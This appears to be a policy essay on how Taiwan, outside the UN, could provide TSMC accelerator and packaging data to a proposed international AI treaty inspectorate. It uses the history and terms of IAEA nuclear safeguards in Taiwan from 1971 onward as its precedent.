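# How Taiwan, outside the UN system, could give chip data to an international AI inspectorate

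## Why Taiwan's chip data matters and why Taiwan cannot simply report it

An AI inspectorate is a proposed international body that would check whether governments keep an agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence. If governments set one up, much of its work would be counting accelerators, the chip packages that companies build to train and run AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has the best records of how many there are, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. Taiwan has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971 and cannot join most treaties. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a 1971 agreement to which the United States is also a party. That precedent is the main reason to think that chip data could reach an AI inspectorate too.

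Suppose a country declares that it holds 3 million accelerators, and inspectors visit every data centre on its list and count 3 million. This confirms the list for those sites but wouldn't reveal accelerators in a warehouse the country left off. To detect those, inspectors need a separate source for how many accelerators the country's buyers received. If the records of manufacturers and sellers total 3.4 million, 400,000 accelerators are unaccounted for.

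### What an inspectorate would count

Most proposals for AI agreements, whatever they would restrict, depend on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the usual sequence. Inspectors first locate the chips at some starting date, either by using each country's own report, backed by visits, or by monitoring the fabrication plants. They then keep the chips under watch, with cameras in the data centres or with hardware on the chip that attests to its location. Only then can they check whether anyone is using the chips for a training run above an agreed limit. Scher and Thiergart prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because such data centres may be hard to find and partly because the supply chain is narrow.

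The nuclear record supports this view. Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares and accounts for its nuclear material, and inspectors check the account. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the early version of this system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection. An AI inspectorate that relied only on national declarations would have the same weakness.

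No agreement that would have an inspectorate count accelerators is in force yet. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how Washington and Beijing could check each other. That makes Taiwan's position very awkward, because most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims but neither Beijing nor Washington governs.

### How much TSMC's records would cover

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and it makes most of the advanced chips that matter to an inspectorate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks the industry, reports that TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, primarily in Taiwan, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. In its work on 2025 supply, Epoch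 AI put TSMC's share of all advanced-node fabrication, for phones and PCs as well as AI, at about 90%. TSMC's best-known market share is lower, but it covers chips of every kind and so is less useful here. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that TSMC took 72.5% of the contract chipmaking business in the second quarter of 2026.

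Making an accelerator requires advanced packaging as well as fabrication. Advanced packaging joins one or more logic dies, which do the computing, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the dies and the memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. Handel Jones, an analyst at International Business Strategies, estimates that TSMC does about 95% of the world's advanced packaging (New York Times, quoted in Parekh, *AI*).

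Packaging records are more useful to an inspectorate than wafer records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, since most such wafers become processors for phones, PCs and networking equipment. The same four companies take roughly 80–85% of CoWoS output, and Epoch's separate estimate for 2025, by value, is over 90%. A count of finished CoWoS packages would therefore be close to a count of accelerators, whereas a wafer count would include mostly other chips and leave inspectors to guess how many dies per wafer worked.

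It would also cover chips that TSMC makes in the United States. TSMC's first Arizona plant is in production, but La Tercera's *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar*, a Chilean newspaper article drawing on CNBC's 2026 reporting, says that all of TSMC's own advanced packaging is in Taiwan. In July 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) still listed crucial packaging steps for Nvidia's Blackwell chips among those done offshore. TSMC told investors and customers in May that it expected to begin work on an Arizona packaging facility this year, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. CoWoS packaging will reach Arizona in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to 聯合新聞網's *紐時：美國先進封裝仍幾乎仰賴台積電 成為AI重大瓶頸*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report, and until then dies made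 in Arizona must cross the Pacific before they become accelerators.

For an inspectorate, outside estimates would be a rough substitute for TSMC's own records. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes industry estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year (65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025) and draws a straight line between them. It infers unit sales by dividing each designer's revenue by an assumed average price. These methods are good enough for studying an industry, but not for accusing a government of cheating. Estimates are even less certain for chips that someone wants to hide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that serves as a unit of computing power).

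TSMC's records would not close that gap alone. They could show how many chips left the factory, but the customer who ordered the chips, and that customer's own customers, would know where they went. Some accelerators never pass through TSMC. Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up roughly 6% of the 2025 total in Epoch's data. Intel does some advanced packaging in New Mexico and Oregon, and TSMC outsources part of its own. For commercial reasons, at least one start-up, Majestic Labs, is designing an AI processor to avoid TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but a government that wanted uncounted chips could do the same.

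The records would provide an early and reliable total. In Epoch's model, TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. An inspectorate with regular access would see a production surge some months before the chips reached any data centre. It would need that access continuously, because the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, so a single declaration would soon cover only a small part of the stock.

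### What Resolution 2758 decided

If Taiwan were an ordinary UN member, its government could sign the agreement, collect TSMC's figures and file a declaration. It cannot do this as a result of a UN General Assembly vote on 25 October 1971.

The Republic of China was a founding member of the UN. Its government, under Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist party, lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, but it kept China's UN seat until 1971, while the People's Republic governed the mainland. That year, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution, reproduced in full in *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (Thant, 1971), restored "all its rights" to the People's Republic, recognised its representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-Shek" from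 the UN and from "all the organizations related to it".

Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China, the name under which Chiang's government had held the seat, and it contains no statement about who has sovereignty over the island. The United States had backed a draft that would have seated the People's Republic while keeping a place for the Republic of China, but the Assembly never voted on it because Resolution 2758 passed first. An American-backed motion to require a two-thirds majority for the expulsion had already failed by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

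The government of the People's Republic of China holds that the absence of the word "Taiwan" from Resolution 2758 changes nothing. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that the UN admits only representatives of sovereign states. It says that Taiwan, as part of China, could have no representatives of its own, and that a resolution expelling "the Taiwan authorities" would have implied that it did. According to the paper, the drafters could not write "Republic of China" either, because the body using that name in 1971 was no longer the government that had signed the UN Charter in 1945. The paper also cites later UN documents that refer to "Taiwan, Province of China" and opinions of the UN Secretariat's legal office that treat Taiwan as a province "with no separate status".

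The United States and some other governments now contest this reading. The text gives them some support, since the Assembly decided who represents China and wrote nothing about Taiwan's status. But UN practice supports the reading much more strongly than the text does, and an inspectorate would have to deal with that practice. Although a legal opinion from the Secretariat lacks the authority of a vote by member states, it guides the officials who decide whose letters the UN will accept and under what name.

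The phrase about related organisations extended the decision beyond the General Assembly, and Taiwan today belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA. But its exclusion was slower and less complete than the word "forthwith" in the resolution suggests. In 1979 the US Congress was still legislating about Taiwan's "continued membership" of international financial institutions. Taiwan still belongs to several bodies outside the UN, often under a modified name, such as "Chinese Taipei" in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and "Taipei,China" at the Asian Development Bank.

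An AI inspectorate inside the UN family would inherit the UN's practice, under which China's declaration would cover Taiwan. Beijing would then be answerable for the production figures of factories whose records it has no power to inspect, which would leave a gap in the inspectorate's accounts.

### The one-China principle and the one-China policy

The one-China principle is Beijing's position and differs from the "one-China policy". Under the principle, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs defines it, there is only one China, Taiwan is an inalienable part of its territory, and the government of the People's Republic is the sole legal government of all China.

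Washington's one-China policy does not endorse Beijing's claim that Taiwan is part of China. In the joint communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, the United States recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China, but only "acknowledge[d] the Chinese position" on Taiwan, meaning that it noted Beijing's view without adopting it. *Taiwan* (Dumbaugh 1998), a collection of the main documents for the Congressional Research Service, also summarises the "Six Assurances" that Washington gave Taipei in 1982, which included a promise not to become involved in determining Taiwan's sovereignty.

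Beijing counts 183 countries that have diplomatic relations with it "on the basis of the one-China principle". The United States is one of them, but it did not fully endorse the principle in its own communiqué, so the number is a poor guide to what each government has accepted. The difference between Beijing's principle and Washington's one-China policy matters for a chip-data agreement. American negotiators can deal with Taipei on a technical subject without taking a view on sovereignty, and the policy gives them reason to prefer doing so. Under Beijing's principle, however, any agreement Taipei signs as a government makes a claim about sovereignty, whatever the subject.

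### How Washington deals with Taiwan without recognising it

When the United States moved its recognition to Beijing, it wanted to keep its decades of agreements with Taipei. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, approved on 10 April 1979. The Act generally lets American law apply as though recognition had not changed. Wherever a US statute refers to foreign countries or governments, courts and agencies must read it as including Taiwan.

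The United States and Taiwan could not sign agreements through ministers and ambassadors, as governments normally do. Section 6 of the Act therefore routes American dealings through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a nonprofit corporation under District of Columbia law. When US law authorises an agency to make an agreement with Taiwan, the agency makes it by or through AIT. Section 10 calls for a counterpart "instrumentality", established by Taiwan, that the US president judges to have the necessary authority under Taiwan's own laws. The Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) fills that role. Under section 10 the US government may accept from it any "performance, communication, assurance, undertaking, or other action", which is broad enough to cover both a quarterly file of production figures and a promise to keep sending one.

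In section 4(c) of the Taiwan Relations Act, Congress approved the continuation of all treaties and other international agreements, including multilateral conventions, that were in force between the United States and Taiwan on 31 December 1978, until lawfully terminated. This clause covered the nuclear safeguards agreement that the IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States signed on 6 December 1971.

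Section 4(c) has two limits that matter for chips. It is American law, so it settled the question for American courts and agencies but could not oblige the IAEA, let alone Beijing, to agree. It also covers only agreements that existed before 1979, and none of those dealt with AI accelerators. A new agreement would have to go through AIT and TECRO from the start, and an international body would have to be willing to sign it with them.

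### Membership, obligation, supply and receipt

Participation in an international body involves at least four things, and Taiwan can have some of them without the others, though arguments about Taiwan often treat participation as all or nothing.

A member of an inspectorate would vote on its rules and budget and help choose its director. Resolution 2758 is about membership, specifically who may occupy China's seat.

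An obligation is a legal duty, such as declaring every accelerator that TSMC packages in a quarter and letting inspectors check the declaration against the company's books. A government can accept such a duty towards a body it does not belong to, as Taiwan has done with the IAEA for more than half a century.

Supplying information requires neither membership nor an obligation to report. TSMC could send an inspectorate a spreadsheet if its contracts and Taiwan's laws allowed, and could then decline to send another.

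An inspectorate would produce findings, warnings about smuggling routes, and perhaps totals for other countries. It could take Taiwan's figures every month without sharing any of this in return, and Taiwan would have no vote to use in objecting.

The inspectorate in the opening example, which is looking for 400,000 missing accelerators, needs supply data above all. How far it could rely on that data would depend on whether anyone was obliged to provide it. If TSMC sent its figures voluntarily and left out one customer, inspectors would have a wrong total but no breach to cite. If Taiwan's government had committed to declaring everything, the same omission would be a violation, and inspectors would have the right to go and check.

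## How nuclear inspections in Taiwan outlasted its expulsion, 1971 to 1984

Taiwan's government accepted IAEA inspection while it still held China's seat at the agency. The IAEA has its own members, who meet once a year in a General Conference, and a smaller Board of Governors that takes most decisions between those meetings. In December 1971 the Board excluded Taipei's representatives, but the IAEA's permanent staff, its secretariat, kept planning inspections in Taiwan and sent an inspector in October 1972. Beijing refused to accept the inspections in 1972 but had agreed by 1983 not to oppose them.

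### An agreement signed between two votes

The United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear material and equipment under a 1955 cooperation agreement, which allowed only peaceful uses and gave Washington the right to check. The two governments handed the checking to the IAEA in an agreement signed on 21 September 1964, which the trilateral agreement of 6 December 1971 replaced. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) shows that the 1964 date belongs to the earlier agreement, although Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, dates the trilateral agreement to 1964.

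The difference matters because an agreement from 1964 would have come well before the vote on China's seat, whereas the 1971 agreement came in the middle of the dispute. The Board of Governors approved the request for it on 23 February 1971, eight months before the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 on 25 October. On 27 September, four weeks before the Assembly's vote, the General Conference elected "China", which then meant Taipei's government, to a Board term running until 1973 (IAEA, *Election of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1971).

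The three parties signed in Vienna six weeks after that vote. Sigvard Eklund, the Director General, signed for the IAEA, Tsiang-chang Liu for the Republic of China and Dwight Porter for the United States. The agreement took effect at once. Three days later, on 9 December, the Board adopted a resolution, proposed by Romania and twelve other countries, that recognised the People's Republic as the only government with the right to represent China in the IAEA. The parties seem to have hurried to sign before the Board acted, though this is inferred only from the dates.

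Whether Liu still had standing to sign depends on whether Resolution 2758, with its phrase about related organisations, bound the IAEA from 25 October. If it did, his government had already lost its place there when he signed. If the IAEA had to decide for itself, he signed three days before its Board voted. UN practice gives the second reading some support, because bodies inside the UN, such as UNICEF, applied the resolution automatically, while the IAEA's Board held its own vote. The IAEA's lawyers also treated the Board's December resolution as the dividing line, according to a telegram of 15 March 1972 from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna.

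The inspectors could also rely on other agreements. If the 1971 agreement was void, it presumably could not have replaced the one from 1964, which would have stayed in force. A separate agreement between the IAEA and the Republic of China, without the United States, covered a single site, the Taiwan Research Reactor. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency and the Republic* (1969) gives its entry into force as 13 October 1969, two years before Taiwan's expulsion. The 1972 dispute was mostly about this reactor, which Canada was supplying.

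### What Taipei lost and what it kept

The IAEA cut ties with Taiwan after the Board's vote. Its annual report for the year to 30 June 1972, *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1972), records that all technical cooperation and research support in Taiwan had ended or would end during 1972.

The same report still lists the trilateral agreement and the 1969 agreement as in force. Its table of safeguarded reactors lists three under "China", all in Taiwan: a small pool reactor at Hsinchu, a zero-power reactor (one that produces almost no heat) at Lung-Tan, and the 40-megawatt Taiwan Research Reactor. According to a footnote, the list of agreements implies no opinion on the legal status of the countries and authorities it names.

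Taipei lost its vote and the IAEA's technical help, but it still had to accept inspections. This arrangement was easier to defend than it may look. Technical help is a benefit of membership, so continuing it would have meant treating Taipei's government as a member in good standing. Ending inspections would have rewarded the excluded government by lifting a burden and leaving its reactors unwatched.

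### The secretariat's case for carrying on

Much of the inside story of 1972 comes from declassified and translated telegrams that Romania's embassy in Vienna sent home. They need to be read with care, because Romania had led the move to exclude Taipei and its diplomats were recording what IAEA officials and other embassies chose to tell them. At least one technical detail is also wrong. A telegram gives the Canadian reactor's capacity as 600 MWh, which is a unit of energy, though the mistake may be the translator's. However, the telegrams are consistent from March to December about what the secretariat was arguing.

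In *Control by the International Atomic Energy Agency in Taiwan* (1972), Nicolae Ecobescu, Romania's deputy foreign minister, summarised the IAEA secretariat's position and advised his minister on how to respond. The secretariat held that its agreements with Taipei predated Taiwan's exclusion and that the IAEA can inspect states that are not members. It added that nobody had clearly decided to end the inspections, and that Canada, as the supplier, required them.

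*Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (Aninoiu, 1972) reports two more arguments for inspecting Taiwan that the IAEA secretariat had made in the spring. The first was that Taiwan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. Taiwan had not yet concluded the safeguards agreement that the treaty requires, but the secretariat thought the IAEA had to inspect anyway. The second was that forbidding inspection would endanger security in the Far East.

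The case for continuing inspections rested mainly on the fact that nobody had ordered them to stop. The lawyers held that the agreements stayed valid until the Board decided otherwise. According to the March telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna, the secretariat would also take silence after the trilateral agreement's publication as a sign that no member objected. The embassy believed that the IAEA had published the text under American pressure, and that it had waited until after the Board's meeting of 29 February so that the Board would not debate it.

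The dates fit that suspicion. The IAEA circulated the agreement on 8 March 1972, just over a week after the Board met and 93 days after the signing. It had published the 1969 agreement with Taipei 17 days after it took effect. The delay did prevent an early debate on the agreement, but one comparison can't establish a motive, and the secretariat might have been slow because it was unsure of its legal ground.

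The embassy thought that Eklund generally favoured breaking off ties with Taipei's representatives and might even welcome a Board debate that would give him instructions. By September he still had none. Popescu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*, reported Eklund's position as one of his directors had described it: the secretariat would feel obliged to inspect the Canadian reactor unless the Board or the General Conference cancelled the agreements that autumn. Neither body cancelled them.

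Inspections would therefore continue unless opponents won a decision to stop them. On this point the precedent is least helpful for chip data, because an AI inspectorate would have no earlier agreement with Taipei to continue. Someone would have to win a decision to begin.

The people pressing for inspection had reasons besides the legal argument. Aninoiu named the American and Canadian governments; John Hall, the American deputy director general; and the Japanese head of the legal department, whose name the telegram spells Shinyichi Sughihara. Aninoiu attributed Hall's view to his nationality. Sughihara openly cited his government's interest, telling the Romanians that giving up the inspections would put Japan's security at risk. Rudolf Rometsch, the inspector general, also wanted to continue. These interests help to explain why officials pushed an argument from silence so hard, though they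 don't make the argument wrong.

### Romania's objection

Romania considered any inspection in Taiwan a violation of the December resolution. The objection has some force, because the resolution required the Chairman and the Director General to take all the actions that followed from it, and inspecting under agreements with the Republic of China meant dealing with the government whose representatives the Board had just excluded. Romanian diplomats also argued that inspections would make it harder for Beijing to take its place in the IAEA.

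The legal part of this case is weaker than the diplomats made it sound. The resolution settled who represented China in the IAEA, but the Romanian telegrams contain no argument for the claim that it ended the safeguards agreements. Beijing also could not have taken over the obligations in practice, because it did not control the reactors.

The secretariat also doubted that stopping the inspections would persuade Beijing to join. By late November 1972, Romania's own embassy had come to agree, after a Chinese delegate's speech at the UN suggested that Beijing was content to stay outside for a while.

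### The first inspection, and Beijing's refusal

The inspection slipped from spring to autumn. In April the secretariat was planning a visit in May or June, and Eklund wanted to go to Beijing to discuss the inspection and Chinese membership. Aninoiu reported that the IAEA was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" and keep Beijing informed of all the details.

The secretariat eventually set the visit for 23–25 October 1972. Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*, reported that the secretariat was acting mainly at Canada's request and would send Lewis Solem, the American head of its Far East section. Solem would also check equipment that the United States had supplied earlier. T. Hammond, Canada's deputy representative at the IAEA, told the Romanians that his government would explain the inspection to Beijing. It would argue that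 inspection protected the security of the whole region, including China, and that a supplier of nuclear equipment shares responsibility for how its customer uses it. The Romanians wanted to be the first to tell the Chinese embassy about the visit.

The inspection took place as planned. In a telegram of 29 November, the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) called it the IAEA's first in Taiwan. The IAEA had held safeguards responsibilities there since 1964, so this may have meant only the first inspection after the exclusion or the first at that reactor. The inspectors visited before the reactor began operating, to check the progress of construction and meet the people who would run it. An IAEA official told the Romanians that the inspection had found nothing worrying. But the IAEA, Canada and Taiwan's neighbours were worried about the reactor's future output, which the official expected to reach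 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year within two or three years. That is enough for at least one bomb a year. The secretariat already expected to make a second inspection around the middle of 1973.

Canada failed to win Beijing over. On 30 November Aninoiu (1972) wrote to Ecobescu again, relaying what he had heard from Sung En-Fan, first counsellor at the Chinese embassy in Vienna. Sung said that the Canadian embassy in Beijing had recently approached the Chinese foreign ministry to justify the inspections and obtain its tacit approval. The ministry replied that it rejected any continuation of the inspections and would accept no further contact between the IAEA and Taiwan.

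This is a Chinese diplomat's account, told to a friendly colleague, of a conversation in another city, and Sung had reason to make the refusal sound firm. But Ecobescu, drawing on Romania's contacts in Beijing as well as Vienna, gave a matching account two weeks later, writing that China wanted the IAEA to cease all contact with Taiwan.

Beijing could act on its refusal through Romania. Beijing had not taken up the place that the Board had opened for it, but Romania sat on the Board, held one of its vice-chairmanships, and was ready to raise the matter on Beijing's behalf. The embassy advised waiting until Beijing asked. It suggested that, in the meantime, Romania's representative tell Eklund privately that the inspections violated the resolution and that Romania would go to the Board if they continued. On 15 December, Ecobescu recommended an even milder course, in which Romania would take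 no action on the inspections but would inform Beijing of them and ask whether it had any suggestions.

The telegrams do not record a reply. The IAEA was still carrying out inspections in 1983, so either Beijing never asked for a vote or its request did not end them. Beijing may have thought an organisation it did not plan to join was hardly worth the effort, or it may have been privately content for someone else to watch Taiwan's plutonium while it denounced the arrangement. The Romanian embassy thought indifference the likelier explanation. Beijing had refused to approve the inspections in 1972, but they could continue without its approval.

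### The understanding of 1983

Beijing's application to join the IAEA reached the Board on 14 September 1983. The IAEA's *Application for Membership of the Agency* (1983) reproduces the foreign minister's two-sentence letter in full. In it, the minister promised to abide by the IAEA's Statute and carry out the obligations of membership, and made no reservation about Taiwan.

The bargaining over Taiwan took place elsewhere. The main source for it is the CIA's *China's Entry into the IAEA* (1983), a secret memorandum dated 6 October, the day the Board recommended China's admission. The CIA's analysts saw three problems with Chinese membership. China was exporting nuclear material without safeguards, and it wanted a permanent Board seat when none was vacant, but both issues could wait. The third problem was the inspections in Taiwan, on which the parties needed an agreement before the General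 Conference voted.

The understanding mostly concerned how the IAEA would describe Taiwan and its role. IAEA officials, with American support, assured Beijing that the agency would call Taiwan's part in the trilateral arrangement "non-governmental" and would refer to the island as "Taiwan, China" in its publications. Beijing told American officials that it did not oppose continued inspections, provided they were consistent with its position that Taiwan is not a separate state. Chinese officials also acknowledged that the inspections were in China's interest.

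The CIA's account gives no sign that anyone rewrote the trilateral agreement. In it, the "Government of the Republic of China" undertakes not to use listed material for military purposes, and that government's representative signed it. The description "non-governmental" therefore fits the agreement poorly, but Beijing could accept it, and the inspectors lost no access because of it.

In talks with Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund as Director General, Chinese officials called the agreement only an "interim solution". Blix told American officials he expected that China, once inside the IAEA, would call the agreement illegal and ask to renegotiate it, but would do so "for the record" and not press the point.

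His forecast faced its first test within a week, when the General Conference admitted China by acclamation on 11 October. China's delegate, Wang Shu, then spoke. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1984), which summarises the speeches, Wang said that Taiwan had entered the IAEA and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty by usurping China's name, and he dismissed everything Taipei had done there as illegal and without effect. He recalled the Board's resolution of December 1971 and asked the IAEA to take practical steps to rearrange its safeguards relationship with Taiwan "in such a way as to make it non-governmental".

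Blix had judged the tone well. But Wang attacked the acts of Taipei's authorities in general, without naming the trilateral agreement, and asked for a rearrangement rather than an end to inspections. The IAEA had already promised, in substance, what he asked for. He spoke after the vote, so his remarks could not delay his country's admission. The summary records no reply to him on Taiwan from any delegate. Shortly before, the American delegate had remarked that every country with a significant nuclear programme would now be a member, which was true only if Taiwan was not counted as a country or its programme was not considered significant.

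Wang's use of "non-governmental" is also the best public support for the CIA's account. The term appears in the secret memorandum and, five days later, in a Chinese speech, so the two sides had very likely agreed on it beforehand. The formal papers of China's admission don't mention the understanding. The IAEA's *Application by the People's Republic of China for Membership of the Agency* (1983), the resolution that approved the admission, covers only membership and the sums China would owe.

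China's membership took effect on 1 January 1984, and the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* show it on the Board continuously from that year. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2004* still uses the new name for Taiwan. It counts safeguards agreements in force in "152 States (and with Taiwan, China)", which includes Taiwan without counting it as a state.

### Why Beijing's answer changed

Canada had planned to tell Beijing in 1972 that the inspections served China's own security, and Beijing turned it down. By 1983 Chinese officials were making much the same point to the Americans.

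In 1972 Beijing showed no wish to join the IAEA. But in 1983 Wang told the General Conference that China was preparing to build its first nuclear power plants, in the east and south of the country, and looked forward to working with others. The CIA expected membership to make nuclear cooperation with Japan and the United States easier. No Chinese document cited here confirms it, but it is reasonable to infer that a fight over Taiwan's inspections would have hurt Beijing's interests in 1983, whereas saying no to a Canadian diplomat in 1972 had not.

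Beijing also received a better offer in 1983. Canada had earlier asked it to tacitly approve contact between the IAEA and Taipei and, as far as Sung's account goes, had offered nothing in return. Under the 1983 terms, Beijing had to give up only active opposition. It could keep its legal objection and state it in public, and the IAEA would print a name that placed Taiwan in China. The CIA's memorandum documents these terms, but we can only guess how much they mattered to Beijing compared with membership itself.

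Washington's position had also changed. When the trilateral agreement came into force, the United States still recognised Taipei as the government of China. By 1983 it had dealt with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan for four years, so the American side of the arrangement already ran through a formally private body. This probably made the "non-governmental" label easier to offer and to believe, though the CIA's analysts did not draw the connection. They also did not mention Taiwan's covert weapons work of the 1970s, which would have given Beijing a strong reason to want inspectors there.

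Of these changes, Beijing's wish to join the IAEA probably mattered most, because it explains the timing. The agency could have offered a different name for Taiwan in any year after 1971, but Beijing had little reason to bargain over one until it wanted to join. The CIA's analysts doubted that Beijing would challenge the arrangement soon, but they expected trouble if relations with Washington worsened, or if someone decided that the existing safeguards on Taiwan were no longer adequate and asked for more.

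## How the nuclear arrangement works, and what it caught and missed

In March 1998 the IAEA asked for stronger safeguards on Taiwan, and Taiwan's nuclear regulator agreed by letter three months later. Inspectors in Taiwan now rely on those letters, on the trilateral agreement of 1971, and on an agreement that AIT and TECRO signed in December 2013.

These documents give the IAEA a good account of the nuclear material that Taiwan declares, and some means of looking for undeclared material. The later two documents are untested against a government determined to cheat, because Taiwan's covert weapons programme ended in 1988, ten years before the letters. It ended because the United States had an informant inside it and insisted that Taiwan close it.

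### A fuel shipment under the 1971 agreement

When an American company ships fuel for a power reactor in Taiwan, the American and Taiwanese governments must notify the IAEA jointly, normally within two weeks of the fuel's arrival, under the agency's text of the trilateral agreement. They therefore have to agree on the figures first. The notice covers the fuel's composition, physical form and quantity, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the names of the sender and the recipient. For large quantities, both governments also promise as much advance warning as possible. They can instead report shipments of source material, such as natural uranium, every three months, provided that no shipment exceeds one metric ton.

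The IAEA has 30 days to reply to both governments. It either confirms that it has listed the fuel in Taiwan's inventory or tells them that it can't apply safeguards to the fuel. If it can't, it may say when, or on what conditions, it could. If the notice arrived on 15 March, the reply is due by 14 April, 44 days after the fuel landed.

The inventory then grows beyond the original shipment. It adds the plutonium that forms in the fuel as the reactor runs, and nuclear material from any other source that is processed or used in listed equipment. Australian uranium that goes through an American-supplied reactor is therefore listed along with American uranium. A building is listed for as long as it contains listed material or equipment. Material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, or for which it has suspended them, stays on the inventory in a separate category.

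Taiwan reports the new plutonium to the IAEA, but the agreement treats the plutonium as listed from the moment the reactor produces it, so it is covered even if the report is late. The IAEA may check Taiwan's calculation of the amount. If they disagree, the IAEA's figure stands until all three parties agree on another.

Moving the fuel requires advance notice to the IAEA. If Taiwan wants to send it to a building that the IAEA has not yet accepted for the inventory, it must wait until the IAEA does so. If the fuel is going to a third country, the two governments notify the IAEA together, and the fuel may leave only if the IAEA will safeguard it there or accepts somebody else's safeguards.

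The agreement uses the IAEA's general safeguards rules of the 1960s for inspections and leaves the practical details to separate arrangements with each government. Taiwan must give the inspectors the same privileges and immunities they have in member states. *IAEA*, a web page that Taiwan's regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, updated in December 2025, mentions both routine and unannounced inspections. Since 1995 the regulator has also kept a nuclear expert in Vienna, attached to Taiwan's unofficial representative office in Austria, to deal with the IAEA day to day.

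The United States also took on duties. If Taiwan sends back plutonium from the programme, the IAEA lists it in an American inventory, and Washington promises not to use it for any military purpose while it is listed there. Every year the IAEA sends both governments copies of both inventories. The American inventory was never likely to hold much, but it meant that the agreement bound both sides, so Washington could not present itself purely as a supervisor.

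### Why American inspectors stepped aside

Section 6 of the trilateral agreement suspends Washington's right, under its 1955 cooperation agreement, to inspect any item on Taiwan's inventory. This spares Taiwan two sets of inspectors at the same reactor, and other governments are more likely to believe findings from an international agency than from Taiwan's main ally.

The United States has suspended its inspection rights but has not given them up. If the IAEA's Board of Governors decides that the agency can no longer ensure that an item is free of military use, section 7 automatically removes the item from the inventory. Because the suspension applies only to listed items, the American right to inspect that item resumes immediately, without a new negotiation. The IAEA may also give Washington whatever information it holds about the item.

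The same wording covers the first 44 days in the example. Taiwan's promise to the IAEA not to put the fuel to military use begins only when the agency lists the fuel, but American rights remain in force until then. At every point, either the IAEA or the United States is entitled to inspect.

This works only because an older bilateral agreement remains in force alongside the trilateral one. Section 6 leaves all the two governments' other rights and duties unchanged, including Taiwan's duty to use American supplies only for peaceful purposes. If the older agreement expired without a replacement, Washington would have no suspended right to revive.

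### Breach and withdrawal

Under section 23, if the Board finds that a government has broken the trilateral agreement, it must call on that government to remedy the breach "forthwith". If the government doesn't do so within a reasonable time, the IAEA is released from its duty to apply safeguards for as long as the Board finds that the IAEA cannot apply them effectively. The Board may also use the penalties in the IAEA's Statute, which include reporting the breach to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, demanding the return of materials and suspending the offender's rights as a member.

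Most of these tools would work poorly against Taiwan. It has had no membership rights to suspend since 1971. Beijing could veto action on a report to the Security Council, where delegates might spend their time arguing about Taiwan's name. Releasing the IAEA from its duty hardly punishes a government that wants fewer inspections. The threat has to come from the United States, which can resume its own inspections and stop supplying fuel.

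Taipei's protection against an unfair finding has weakened too. In a dispute involving all three parties, each names an arbitrator, and those three choose two more. If a party doesn't name its arbitrator within 30 days, any party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Now that Taipei has no UN seat, it is doubtful that the head of a UN court would act on its request. The Board can also order its decisions to take effect before a dispute is settled.

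Section 33 lets any of the three parties end the agreement on six months' notice. The IAEA is one of those parties, so Beijing could in principle persuade a majority of its Board to instruct the agency to withdraw. Even after a withdrawal, the agreement stays in force for plutonium produced in Taiwan until the IAEA tells both governments that it has ended safeguards on that material. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so most of the sensitive material would remain under inspection.

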